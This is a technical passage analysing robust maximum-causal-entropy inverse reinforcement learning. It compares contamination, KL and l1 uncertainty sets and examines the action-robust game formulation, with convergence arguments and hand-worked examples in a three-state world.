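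For the relative-entropy set with limit t, Iyengar reduces the adversary's problem to a search over a single number λ:

min_p Σ p(s′)V(s′) = max_{λ≥0} { −λt − λ log Σ_s′ T^L(s′|s,a) exp(−V(s′)/λ) }

When the maximising λ is positive, the worst distribution is proportional to T^L(s′|s,a) exp(−V(s′)/λ). This adversary shifts probability gradually towards low-value states, whereas the ℓ1 adversary removes all probability from the best outcomes. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve problems of this kind by bisection and conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

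Given n observed transitions from a state-action pair, Iyengar picks the size t of the KL set so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. For two possible next states, 95% confidence and n = 100, t is about 0.019. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) also builds its set as a confidence region from an observed history. The learner in the inverse problem can't set the size this way because it has only the expert's state occupancy, not a count of where each action led.

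Viano and colleagues use the contamination set, which contains every mixture

αT^L + (1−α)T̄

where T̄ is any transition function at all. With probability α the learner's own dynamics apply, and otherwise the adversary sends the agent wherever it wants. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as nature perturbing the transitions arbitrarily with a small probability, and lists uses of the model going back to Huber's work of 1965. Every transition keeps at least a share α of its original probability, so the adversary can add transitions but never remove one.

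The table below illustrates this comparison in the three-state world M(ε), where a1 fails with probability ε. The last two columns give the size a set centred on T^L needs to contain T^E.

| Set | Can add a transition | Can remove a transition | Learner in M(0), expert in M(0.2) | Learner in M(0.2), expert in M(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball of radius r | yes | yes | r ≥ 0.4 | r ≥ 0.4 |
| Relative entropy, limit t | no | yes | never | t ≥ 0.223 |
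| Likelihood, limit t | yes | no | t ≥ 0.223 | never |
| Contamination | yes | no | α ≤ 0.8 | never (for α > 0) |

When a learner's controls always work, the relative-entropy set can't protect the learner against the possibility that the expert's controls sometimes failed. The contamination set handles this case well, and Viano and colleagues built their three-state example for it. The contamination set can't handle the reverse case, where the learner's controls sometimes fail but the expert's always worked.

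### The contamination set is not an ℓ1 ball

Viano and colleagues write that their contamination set is equivalent to an ℓ1 ball containing all dynamics within distance 2(1−α) of T^L. Every member of the contamination set lies in this ball, because it differs from T^L by (1−α)(T̄ − T^L) and the ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most 2. But the ball may also contain dynamics that are not in the contamination set.

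Suppose a world has two states, an action has T^L = (0.5, 0.5), and α = 0.8. The contamination adversary must keep 80% of each probability, or 0.4 per state, and can distribute the remaining 0.2 freely, so the first state's probability can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The ball has radius 0.4, which lets its adversary move 0.2 of probability in either direction, so the range is 0.3 to 0.7. The contamination adversary is weaker because it has to take its 0.2 proportionally from both states, 0.1 from each. If it puts all 0.2 on the second state, half of that only replaces what it took from there.

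In this example, the contamination set contains the whole ball only if α is at most 0.6. The opponent strength 1−α must then be at least 0.4, twice what the claimed equivalence suggests. If T^L gave one of the states a probability of 0.2 or less, no positive α would be small enough, because the ball would include distributions that remove that transition entirely.

The two sets coincide when T^L is deterministic. If an action always leads to state s*, the ℓ1 distance from T^L to any other distribution T is 2(1 − T(s*)). This distance is at most 2(1 − α) exactly when T(s*) ≥ α, which is also the only condition the contamination set imposes. In M(0), the example in which the robust method does best, every action is deterministic, so the two sets are the same.

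The literature on robust reinforcement learning has the relation right. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) says that the contamination set is a subset of the total-variation ball of radius 1−α, which is the same ball, since total variation is half the ℓ1 distance. (It then calls the larger set "less conservative", which seems to be the wrong way round, because a minimum over a larger set can only be lower.)

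### Which experts the set covers

It is easy to check whether a particular expert's world belongs to the contamination set. If it does, T^E = αT^L + (1−α)T̄ for some T̄, and solving for T̄ gives

T̄(s′|s,a) = ( T^E(s′|s,a) − αT^L(s′|s,a) ) / (1−α)

For each state-action pair these numbers add up to one automatically, so they are probabilities as long as none is negative. The expert's world is therefore in the set exactly when

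T^E(s′|s,a) ≥ αT^L(s′|s,a) for every s, a and s′

The largest α for which the uncertainty set contains the expert's dynamics is the smallest ratio T^E/T^L over all transitions possible in the learner's world. It equals 1 only if the two worlds are identical. If any of those transitions is impossible in the expert's world, the smallest ratio is zero and no positive α works.

This makes the set asymmetric. An expert whose environment goes wrong more often than the learner's is easy to cover, but one whose environment is more reliable is hard or impossible to cover. Suppose the learner's car sometimes skids on a wet road, while the demonstrator's car has better tyres and never does. Giving the adversary more power can't bring the demonstrator's car into the set, because the adversary can only add accidents, not prevent the learner's skids.

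The difference can be large in the grid worlds that Viano and colleagues use in their experiments. Each move there goes as intended except that, with some noise probability, the agent lands on a cell chosen uniformly at random. If the learner's noise is 0.05 and the expert's is 0.1, α can be as high as about 0.95. If the two noise levels are swapped, α can be at most 0.5, because every unintended cell is half as likely in the expert's world as in the learner's. The dynamics distance is just under 0.1 in both cases, so if the set were an ℓ1 ball, α could be about 0.95 in both. An expert with no noise is outside the set whenever the learner has any.

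A policy is guaranteed at least its worst-case return under any dynamics in the uncertainty set. It may still do well under dynamics outside the set, but the worst-case calculation gives no reason to expect that. Choosing α when T^E is unknown is a separate problem, but a rule based only on the dynamics distance can leave T^E outside the set.

### A robust planner with a shorter horizon

The full contamination set has a surprisingly simple effect on planning. Whatever the agent does, the adversary's best use of its share 1−α is to send the agent to the state with the lowest value in the whole world. Call that value m. The robust Bellman equation becomes

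V(s) = R(s) + αγ max_a Σ_s′ T^L(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ(1−α)m

The last term is the same for every state and every action. Call it c, and define W(s) = V(s) − c/(1−αγ), which lowers or raises all the values by the same amount. Substituting this into the equation cancels the constant and leaves

W(s) = R(s) + αγ max_a Σ_s′ T^L(s′|s,a) W(s′)

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the learner's own world, with discount factor αγ in place of γ. Since V and W rank actions identically, the robust policy is the optimal policy of a more impatient agent. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the new discount factor is 0.72, and the effective horizon falls from 10 steps to about 3.6. The robust agent would wait at most two extra steps for a reward twice as large, compared with six under the original discount factor.

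Several papers on robust reinforcement learning contain versions of this result. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that a robust problem with a contamination set has the same optimal policy as an ordinary problem with discount factor γ(1−R), where R is our 1−α. The paper uses this to illustrate the limited applicability of such sets. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the optimal policy is deterministic because the adversary's penalty doesn't depend on the policy.

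*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) obtains the smaller discount factor by assuming a "fail state" whose value is always zero, which makes m zero and leaves no constant to remove. The paper interprets the result more favourably, as evidence that a smaller discount factor gives more robustness, but warns that the original factor should still be used when testing the policy. The same caution applies here, because the true return and the expert's occupancy both use γ = 0.9, even if the learner plans with 0.72.

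The equivalence also holds for the soft-optimal policies of MCE IRL, because a constant added to every Q(s,a) cancels in Q − V. So for any fixed reward θ, the policy that is robust over the full contamination set is the soft-optimal policy in the learner's world with discount factor αγ. The existing algorithm can find this policy without an adversary if γ is replaced with αγ.

An ℓ1 ball has the same effect when T^L is deterministic, because the two sets then coincide. When T^L is stochastic, an ℓ1 adversary can change which action looks best, even apart from any effect on the horizon. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while another leads to a state worth 1.5 for certain, and no state is worth less than 0. The expected values are 2 and 1.5. An ℓ1 adversary that can move 0.2 of the probability can remove the chance of reaching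 the state worth 10, so the worst-case values are 0 and 1.2, and the second action looks better. A contamination adversary with α = 0.8 multiplies both expected values by 0.8, giving 1.6 and 1.2, so the first action still looks better.

The contamination adversary can cause a crash from any state with the same probability, however far away the car in front is, so the learner gains no protection against it by keeping its distance. This is an odd kind of robustness for a driver, since a longer gap makes mistakes less dangerous and one would expect a cautious learner to leave one. The learner may even leave a shorter gap than before if the danger of driving close lies several steps ahead.

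The set can also contain worlds far worse than the one it was meant to cover. With α = 0.8, the set for the learner in M(0) includes the expert's world M(0.2), where always taking a1 earns 5.4. But the adversary can also move the agent to the bad state with probability 0.2 at every step, even from the good state, which the agent cannot leave in either world. The worst-case return from the start is then about −3.9.

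Much of this comes from letting T̄ be any transition function, including one with jumps that no action in the learner's world could produce. The algorithm Viano and colleagues run limits the adversary to the actions available in the current state. This gives a smaller uncertainty set, and the danger again depends on where the learner is.

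## The learning problem and its solution as a two-player game

Standard MCE IRL looks for the most random policy whose occupancy in the learner's world equals the expert's. In the robust version, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set 𝒯, which is the contamination set around the learner dynamics T^L. Viano and colleagues write the problem as

max over π, min over T in 𝒯: E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −log π(a_t|s_t) ) ], subject to ρ_{π,T} = ρ_E

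where ρ_{π,T} is the occupancy of policy π under the transitions T.

The constraint needs interpretation, because a policy has different occupancies under different transitions. In the three-state world M(0), a learner that always takes a1 spends 90% of its time in the good state, but only 72% if the adversary makes a1 fail a fifth of the time, so it can't match the expert in both cases. Viano and colleagues intend the match to hold under the most adversarial dynamics in the set, and the dual problem makes this more precise.

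### Three nested optimisations

The dual puts a price θ(s) on each state's mismatch, as in the standard method:

min over θ, max over π, min over T in 𝒯: (1/(1−γ)) [ Σ_s ρ_{π,T}(s) ( θ(s) + H_π(s) ) − Σ_s θ(s) ρ_E(s) ]

Here H_π(s) is the entropy of the policy's action choices in state s. Averaging it over the occupancy and dividing by 1−γ gives the causal entropy. (Viano and colleagues drop this factor at one point in their derivation, which only changes the scale of θ.)

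In the innermost problem, θ and π are fixed and the adversary chooses T. The expert's term doesn't involve T, so the adversary minimises the policy's discounted reward plus entropy. It steers the agent towards states with low θ and, where rewards are equal, towards states in which the policy is nearly deterministic, because those contribute little entropy.

For a given θ, the middle optimisation chooses the policy with the highest value after the adversary has responded to it. This is the robust planning problem of the previous section with an entropy bonus added.

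The outer optimisation chooses θ, adjusting the rewards until the learner's policy, acting under the worst-case dynamics, visits each state as often as the expert did. The fitted reward therefore explains the demonstrations as sensible behaviour under adverse dynamics. This explanation, which the standard method cannot express, is reasonable if, for example, the expert drove a car with weak brakes.

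If α = 1, the set contains only T^L. The adversary then has nothing to choose, and the problem is standard MCE IRL again.

For the full contamination set, the soft-optimal policy with discount factor αγ solves the two inner optimisations, so no adversary is needed. Viano and colleagues instead replace the adversary with an opponent who chooses actions, which leads to a different policy.

### Choosing actions instead of transitions

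An adversary who chooses transitions can pick dynamics that the learner can't interact with or simulate. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), Tessler, Efroni and Mannor call robust Markov decision processes an important model that is not feasible in practical applications, and propose limiting the uncertainty to the action that the agent performs. Their agent attempts an action but, with a fixed probability, performs an adversarial action instead. They motivate this setting with robots, which suffer abrupt disturbances and are never modelled exactly.

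Robust MCE IRL uses this idea as follows. The learner's policy is the player and the adversary's policy is the opponent. In each state, both pick an action from the same list. The player's action a takes effect with probability α, and the opponent's action b takes effect with probability 1−α, so the next state follows

T_game(s′|s,a,b) = αT^L(s′|s,a) + (1−α)T^L(s′|s,b)

Both terms contain the learner's own dynamics, so a simulator of the learner's world is enough to play the game. The simulator carries out one player's action, chosen by a biased coin toss. This makes the game practical for Viano and colleagues, who want a learner with access only to its own world to find a robust policy.

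(The notation varies between papers. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, α is the opponent's share, which is 1−α here.)

The player tries to maximise, and the opponent to minimise,

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( θ(s_t) + H_player(s_t) ) ]

This makes the problem a zero-sum Markov game, a Markov decision process in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Only the player receives an entropy bonus for randomising, and it receives the full bonus at every step, including steps on which the opponent's action takes effect.

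The substitution relies on a reward that depends only on the state. Once the player's policy is fixed, its entropy is also a function of the state, so the value depends on which state the agent reaches and not on which player chose the action that led there. If the reward also depended on actions, such as pressing the brake, the game would need a rule for which player's actions count toward it.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor also study a noisy version, in which the opponent perturbs the player's action instead of replacing it. This version requires any weighted average of two actions to be a valid action. That holds for steering angles but not on a grid where the agent can only move in four directions, because "up" and "left" have no valid average. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* shows that the replacement version always has an optimal policy that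 is deterministic and stationary, whereas the noisy version may require the player to randomise.

Later work extended the replacement version to agents who don't know their own dynamics. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives Bellman equations for tasks with a fixed number of steps and an algorithm that learns by trial and error with the best possible order of regret (the return lost while learning). The learner in robust MCE IRL already knows T^L, so it can compute the solution directly.

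### Why the opponent is weaker than the full adversary

Suppose the opponent has settled on a policy. The player then faces an ordinary world with transitions

αT^L(s′|s,a) + (1−α) Σ_b π^opponent(b|s) T^L(s′|s,b)

This is a member of the contamination set, with the sum over b as the arbitrary transition function T̄. The full adversary can therefore imitate any opponent, but not the reverse, because the opponent can only send the agent where some action available in the current state would lead.

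The opponent's T̄ also can't depend on the player's action, whereas the adversary's can. This second restriction doesn't weaken the opponent, because the worst available destination is the same whatever action the player chooses.

For any fixed player policy, a minimum over the opponent's smaller set can't be lower than a minimum over the whole contamination set. Taking the best player policy on each side preserves the order, which gives inequality 8 of Viano and colleagues:

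max over π, min over T in 𝒯 ≤ max over π^player, min over π^opponent

where both sides refer to discounted reward plus entropy. The value of the game is an upper bound on the robust value. It is an optimistic figure for anyone who cares about the whole set, since the player may do worse than this against an adversary who isn't limited to the learner's actions.

The difference can be large. Take M(0) with the true reward, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, and ignore the entropy bonus. The player should always take a1. The opponent can lower the player's return only at the start, where it takes a2, so the return is 9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 5.4. Against the full adversary, the same policy has a return of only −3.9, as calculated earlier.

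In this example, it makes more sense to prepare for the weaker opponent. When that opponent always takes a2, the player is in exactly the expert's world, M(0.2), where a1 fails 20% of the time and nothing else has changed.

In the grid worlds that Viano and colleagues use in their experiments, the expert's noise can move the agent to any cell, however far away. An opponent who picks one of the four moves can't make those long jumps more likely than they already are for the learner. If the expert's noise exceeds the learner's, the expert's transition dynamics therefore lie outside the set that the game covers, whatever the value of α, although the contamination set may still contain them. A policy that is robust in the game then has no worst-case guarantee under the expert's dynamics, though it may still do well.

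Viano and colleagues also offer a bound on the difference between the two sides, their Theorem 7. Its proof compares the policies that are best under each worst case, but leaves out the direct effect of the different transitions on the value. The simulation lemma can supply this. If the opponent's worst case and the adversary's are a distance d apart, the two sides differ by at most

γd ( |θ|max + ½ log|A| ) / (1−γ)²

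where |θ|max is the largest absolute reward. Since both worst cases include the same share α of T^L, d is at most 2(1−α). With γ = 0.9 and d at this maximum, the bound is informative only if the opponent strength 1−α is below about 0.11. Beyond that, it exceeds the largest difference that two values could have anyway.

### Solving the game for a fixed reward

Algorithm 2 of Viano and colleagues solves the game by value iteration for one fixed θ. They took the idea from earlier work by Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar on soft Q-learning in two-player games. The algorithm starts by setting all values to zero. It then goes through the states, and in each one it computes a joint value for every pair of actions, one for the player and one for the opponent:

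Q(s,a,b) = θ(s) + γ Σ_s′ T_game(s′|s,a,b) V(s′)

This is the reward in s plus the discounted value of the next state, given both choices. The next line turns the table of joint values into a single value for the state:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp( min_b Q(s,a,b) )

The minimum gives the opponent's most harmful reply to each of the player's actions, and the log-sum-exp is the soft maximum from standard MCE IRL. The algorithm repeats these two updates until the values stop changing. As with the ordinary soft Bellman equations, each full sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

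The remaining lines extract the two policies. The player's value for action a is its joint value after the most harmful reply, and the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of that value:

Q_player(s,a) = min_b Q(s,a,b)

π^player(a|s) = exp Q_player(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q_player(s,a′)

(The published pseudocode leaves out the exponential in the denominator, but the derivation that follows it is correct.)

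The opponent evaluates its action b by what a soft-optimal player could still achieve against it, and takes the action for which this is lowest:

Q_opponent(s,b) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a,b)

The player randomises and the opponent doesn't because only the player has an entropy bonus. For any values Q(a) and any policy π,

Σ_a π(a) ( Q(a) − log π(a) ) = log Σ_a exp Q(a) − D(π‖π_soft)

where π_soft is proportional to exp Q(a) and D is the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when π = π_soft and positive otherwise, so the player can't do better than π_soft, and its value is then the log-sum-exp. The opponent is minimising a plain average of Q_opponent over its own actions, and no average can be lower than the lowest entry.

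Oddly, the update for V lets the opponent reply to each of the player's actions as if it could see them, while the rule for the opponent's own policy lets the player reply to the opponent. The order of play turns out not to matter here, although it would in rock-paper-scissors, where whoever sees the other's choice wins.

### The opponent as a penalty on risky states

Write E_a[V] for the expected next value under action a, that is, Σ_s′ T^L(s′|s,a)V(s′). Substituting T_game into the joint value gives

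Q(s,a,b) = θ(s) + αγE_a[V] + (1−α)γE_b[V]

The player's action appears in one term and the opponent's in another. The opponent's best choice is therefore the action with the lowest expected next value, whatever the player does, and neither side would gain anything by seeing the other's move. The terms without a can come out of the log-sum-exp, which leaves

V(s) = θ(s) + γ(1−α) min_a E_a[V] + log Σ_a exp( αγE_a[V] )

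π^player(a|s) ∝ exp( αγE_a[V] )

This form follows from the two updates of Algorithm 2, although Viano and colleagues use the joint table throughout. It also needs fewer values per state, for example four expected values instead of sixteen joint values on a grid with four moves.

The separation also explains why the action-robust problem has a deterministic solution when there is no entropy bonus. The log-sum-exp then becomes a maximum, so the player takes the action with the highest E_a[V], and the opponent's presence at that step can't change which action that is.

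Under the full contamination set, the corresponding term was the same in every state and cancelled. In the game, the minimum is over the actions available in s and differs between states.

To see what this does, replace the log-sum-exp with what it equals for the player's policy, namely H_player(s) + αγ Σ_a π^player(a|s)E_a[V]. Rearranging gives

V(s) = θ(s) + H_player(s) + γ Σ_a π^player(a|s)E_a[V] − γ(1−α) ( Σ_a π^player(a|s)E_a[V] − min_a E_a[V] )

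Without the last term, this would be the value of the player's policy in its own environment with no interference. The last term is a penalty proportional to the difference between the value the player expects from its own choice and the value it would get from the worst available action. The penalty is zero if every action leads somewhere equally good, and large in states where a single wrong action would be disastrous.

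A made-up example shows the effect. From a fork, one action leads to a mountain road and the other to a valley road. On the mountain road, one action leads to the destination and the other into a ravine. On the valley road, both actions lead to the destination. Once the agent reaches the destination or the ravine, it stays there forever. In the game, the destination has a value of 10 and the ravine a value of 0. The current θ makes the mountain road worth 1.5 more than the valley road, and γ = 0.9.

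With no opponent, the learner takes the mountain road about 67% of the time. With α = 0.8, the opponent steers it into the ravine on a fifth of its mountain trips, which lowers that road's value by about 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. The valley road keeps its value because the opponent has no bad move there. The learner now takes the mountain road only about 33% of the time.

The full adversary with the same α would have little effect on this choice. It can throw the agent into the ravine from either road, so avoiding the mountain doesn't help, and the learner would still take the mountain road about 65% of the time. Similarly, a driver behind another car has a reason to keep a longer gap in the game but not under the full contamination set, provided that a single bad move is dangerous close up and harmless further back.

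The penalty affects which states the player enters but not how carefully it acts within them. Within a state, the penalty is the same for every action, so it cancels from the player's policy. The factor α in the exponent even makes the player slightly less careful for a given set of values, because its own choice takes effect less often. The player is cautious only earlier, when it can still choose another road. If the opponent strength is set too high, the same mechanism can make a learner avoid places that are safe when nobody interferes.

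### The outer loop

Algorithm 1 fits the reward, given the expert's occupancy, the learner's dynamics and the opponent strength 1−α. It initializes the player, the opponent and θ, then repeats three steps.

The first step computes the occupancy of the mixture policy

π^mix = απ^player + (1−α)π^opponent

in the learner's own world. One can find it by starting with any guess for ρ_mix and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the balance equation, with π^mix as the policy and T^L as the transitions. No other world is involved. The mixture policy in T^L visits the same states as the player does when the opponent keeps interfering.

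The second step updates θ with the gradient

ρ_mix − ρ_E

The gradient with respect to θ has the same form as in standard MCE IRL, with the mixture in place of the learner's policy. The earlier argument for this form still applies because the player and the opponent are already choosing their best replies to each other. Viano and colleagues use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each component of θ based on past gradients.

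The third step runs Algorithm 2 with the new θ to get a new player and a new opponent. The loop then repeats from the first step until it converges. It is harder than in the standard method to determine whether the loop must converge to a matching occupancy, because the opponent's minimization makes the outer problem non-convex.

When the loop ends, the algorithm returns only the player's policy. The opponent modeled disturbances in the expert's environment, and no opponent overrides the player's actions in the learner's environment. The learner therefore uses a different policy from the one that matches the expert, whereas in standard MCE IRL the two are the same.

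### One iteration with numbers

The three-state world is small enough that one complete pass through the loop can be worked out by hand. As before, the learner is in M(0) and the expert was in M(0.2). The expert's occupancy is 0.1 in the start state, 0.72 in the good state and 0.18 in the bad state. The example uses γ = 0.9, α = 0.8 and plain gradient steps of size 1 instead of Adam. Both actions are available in the good and bad states but have no effect there.

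We start with θ = (0, 0, 0). The player then has no reason to prefer either action and takes each half the time. Every state has the same value, so the opponent has no preference either. The pseudocode doesn't specify how to break such ties, and the choice affects the gradient, so we assume that the opponent also takes each action half the time.

The mixture policy takes a1 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and the gradient is

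(0.1 − 0.1, 0.45 − 0.72, 0.45 − 0.18) = (0, −0.27, 0.27)

Subtracting this from θ gives the new rewards (0, 0.27, −0.27). The good state's reward is now 0.54 higher than the bad state's at every step.

Next comes Algorithm 2. In the good state every action leads back to the same place, so the opponent can do no harm and the equation for the value reduces to

V(good) = 0.27 + log 2 + 0.9 V(good)

The solution is V(good) = 9.63, and the same calculation gives V(bad) = 4.23. After the first sweep of value iteration, V(good) is only 0.96, and it takes 44 sweeps to get within 1% of the final value.

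In the start state, a1 leads to a value of 9.63 and a2 to a value of 4.23. The opponent takes a2. The player's advantage from a1 is αγ times the difference, or 0.72 × 5.4 = 3.89, so it takes a1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−3.89)) ≈ 0.98

The value of the start state is

V(start) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.23 + log( exp(0.72 × 9.63) + exp(0.72 × 4.23) ) ≈ 7.72

At the start of the next iteration, the mixture policy takes a1 with probability 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.784, because the opponent never takes it. The mixture's occupancy is about (0.1, 0.706, 0.194), already close to the expert's. The mixture still visits the good state slightly less often than the expert does, so the next gradient step raises that state's reward again, by about 0.014, and the player's probability of taking a1 rises to 0.984.

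The standard method would have reached the same rewards after its first step, since it also starts from a policy that takes each action half the time. But without an opponent, its learner would now take a1 about 99% of the time and spend 89% of its time in the good state, compared with the expert's 72%. The next step would lower the reward of the good state to correct this, and after further steps the learner would take a1 only 80% of the time. In the robust version, the opponent causes the visits to the bad state that are needed to match the expert's, so the player doesn't have to go there on purpose.

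If training stopped after this single iteration, the player would spend about 88% of its time in the good state and 2% in the bad one when acting in the learner's world without the opponent. Its true return would be about 8.6, compared with 5.1 for the mixture policy that the algorithm fitted to the demonstrations and 5.4 for the standard method after convergence.

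## What the procedure converges to and what is guaranteed

For a given reward θ, the inner loop of robust MCE IRL always converges to the same answer. The guarantees for the outer loop are much weaker, because several quite different rewards can make the mixture policy match the expert.

### The inner loop always converges

Viano and colleagues derive the updates of Algorithm 2 but don't prove that repeating them converges. The proof is short. Write B for one sweep over the states:

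(BV)(s) = log Σ_a exp( min_b [ θ(s) + γ Σ_s′ T_game(s′|s,a,b) V(s′) ] )

If two guesses V and W differ by at most δ in every state, the terms in square brackets differ by at most γδ, as with the robust Bellman equation earlier, and the minimum over b can't enlarge this difference. The log-sum-exp, the only new step, can't enlarge it either, because raising all its inputs by some amount raises the output by exactly that amount, and raising only some of them raises it by less. So BV and BW differ by at most γδ in every state.

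An operator with this property is called a γ-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one V satisfies V = BV, and the sweeps converge to it from any starting values. After n sweeps, the largest error is at most γⁿ times the initial one. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes at most 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

The learner can't measure this error directly because it doesn't know the solution. By the contraction property, however, the error after a sweep is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest change during that sweep, or nine times the change at γ = 0.9. An error of ε in the values changes the log-probability of any player action by at most 2αγε. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8 and the same γ, every action probability is within about 1.5% of its correct value.

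In *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Mai and Jaillet (2021) prove more general results of this kind for soft-optimal planning against an adversary. If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the soft Bellman update with a minimum inside the exponential is a γ-contraction, and its fixed point gives the best robust policy. It makes no difference whether the policy or the adversary moves first, even if the set isn't convex. If the set is s-rectangular, they need it to be compact and convex.

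The game belongs to the s-rectangular class because the opponent's choice in a state applies to all of the player's actions at once. Its uncertainty set is compact and convex because the opponent may randomise. In general, an adversary in this class has to minimise a sum of exponentials in every state, which requires a convex solver. In this game, all the exponents rise and fall together, so the opponent only has to pick the action with the lowest expected next value.

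That minimum is also exact, whereas an adversary with a KL set usually finds its worst distribution only approximately. To get values within 0.01 of the solution at γ = 0.9, the error bound of Mai and Jaillet requires solving each of the adversary's problems to within about 0.00003. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also uses KL sets, shows that the robust soft Bellman operator for a fixed policy is a γ-contraction, and that alternately evaluating and improving a policy converges to the best robust policy. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, although the deep-learning algorithm built on it is for continuous ones.

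All these results take the reward as given. Mai and Jaillet also infer rewards, but for a different problem, in which the expert is unsure of the dynamics and plans for the worst case, and the learner knows the expert's uncertainty set. They choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, and they bound the numerical error in that likelihood for a given reward. In a simulated grid world and a highway driving task, their method learned better policies than a standard method that ignored the expert's caution. The learner in robust MCE IRL has less information, since it sees no actions and doesn't know the expert's dynamics.

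### For fixed dynamics, the dual is convex

The outer loop minimises the dual over θ. When the transition probabilities are fixed, each policy's entropy plus the reward-weighted difference between its occupancy and the expert's is a linear function of θ. The dual is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

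Viano and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix, but they infer that the log-probability Q − V is convex because Q and V are, and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Their gradient calculation contains a better argument. When they sum the log-probabilities along a trajectory, most terms cancel, leaving the value of the starting state, which is convex in θ, minus a linear term.

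The same appendix extends the log-loss guarantee of standard MCE IRL to mismatched dynamics. The extended guarantee applies to predictions in the learner's world, evaluated against policies that match the expert's occupancy there. It doesn't limit the error in predicting what the expert did in another world, which can be larger, as the two-state example in the first section showed. Mai and Jaillet also state a robust version, but their formula minimises over the dynamics as well as the prediction, so it gives the loss under the most favourable dynamics in the set instead of the worst.

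### With an opponent, several rewards can match

If the opponent's policy is fixed, the player faces fixed dynamics and the dual is convex. But the opponent changes its policy as θ changes. Since the order of play doesn't matter, the dual of the whole game at each θ is the smallest of these fixed-policy duals over all opponent policies. A minimum of convex functions need not be convex. For example, the minimum of two parabolas side by side has two valleys with a ridge between them.

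At every local minimum θ of the game's dual, the mixture policy's occupancy still equals the expert's exactly. The dual for an opponent whose policy is a best reply at θ is never below the game's dual and equals it at θ, so it also has a local minimum there. This opponent's dual is smooth, so its gradient at θ is zero, which means that the two occupancies are equal.

However, different pairs of player and opponent policies can match the expert. We can see which pair the global minimum selects by swapping the order of the two minimisations and considering one opponent at a time. For each opponent, standard MCE IRL finds the most random player policy that matches the expert despite that opponent's interference. The game's dual then selects the opponent for which this policy is least random, which makes the expert's behaviour seem as deliberate as possible.

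The three-state world shows how this can go wrong. The learner is in M(0), where a1 always leads to the good state, and the expert is in M(0.4), where a1 leads there only 60% of the time. The expert always takes a1. We set γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, so the opponent acts 40% of the time. In one solution, the player always takes a1, as the expert did, and the opponent always takes a2. In another, the opponent always takes a1 and the player takes it only a third of the time. The mixture then takes a1 with probability 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, which also matches the expert's 60% exactly.

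The second solution needs a reward that makes the bad state worth slightly more than the good one. Under that reward, the player tries to reach the bad state, and the opponent harms the player by steering towards the good one.

| Solution | Reward of good state minus bad state | Player's probability of a1 | True return in the learner's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCE IRL | 0.045 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
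| Robust, opponent takes a2 | grows without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 9 |
| Robust, opponent takes a1 | −0.128 | 1/3 | −3 |

The correct solution has the lower dual value, about 6.24 compared with 6.87, but gradient descent may not find it. The starting point θ = (0, 0, 0) lies on the ridge, where the dual value is 6.93. Every state has the same value there, so the opponent's actions are tied and the algorithm must choose how to break the tie. If it picks the first action listed, a1, the mixture takes a1 with probability 0.7. That is more often than the expert reached the good state, so the first gradient step lowers the good state's reward. Plain gradient descent with steps of size 1 then converges to the wrong solution. It converges to the correct one if the tied opponent takes a2 or picks each action with equal probability.

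For this world, Viano and colleagues prove that a suitable opponent eliminates the performance gap, and they recommend α = 0.6 for this expert. Their proof assumes an opponent that moves toward whichever state the expert visited less, which selects the correct solution, but Algorithm 1 contains no such rule. At the recommended α, the wrong solution exists whenever a1 fails between a third and half of the time for the expert, but not when it fails 20% of the time, as in the earlier example.

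### What the existence argument establishes

Viano and colleagues argue that the robust problem is well posed and has a unique solution. They fix one transition function from the uncertainty set and write the ordinary matching problem for it. This problem has a unique soft-optimal policy for any θ. If some policy matches the expert under those transitions, a result of Bloem and Bambos implies that the dual and the original problem have the same value.

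This is correct for each transition function separately, provided that a matching policy exists, which the rank condition of Theorem 2 doesn't ensure. In the robust problem, however, the worst transitions depend on θ and on the policy. Even if there is a solution for every fixed adversary, the three-way problem may have no solution or more than one.

The dual for the full contamination set sometimes has no minimum. One example is the earlier case of an expert in M(0.2) with α = 0.8, where the good state has reward x and the bad state −x. By the earlier worst-case calculation, no policy earns more than about −3.9x against the full adversary. Subtracting the expert's total of 5.4x leaves at most about −9.3x, and the entropy adds at most 6.9. The dual is therefore at most about 6.9 − 9.3x, which falls without limit as x grows.

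In the original problem, always taking a1 from the start matches the expert under M(0.2), which belongs to the set. Strong duality therefore fails if a match under one member of the set is enough. No policy matches under every member, so the original problem would be infeasible if that were required. The game's dual stays above 6.24 here because the opponent can't move the agent out of the good state. But the game's dual also has no lower bound if, for some opponent, no player policy matches the expert.

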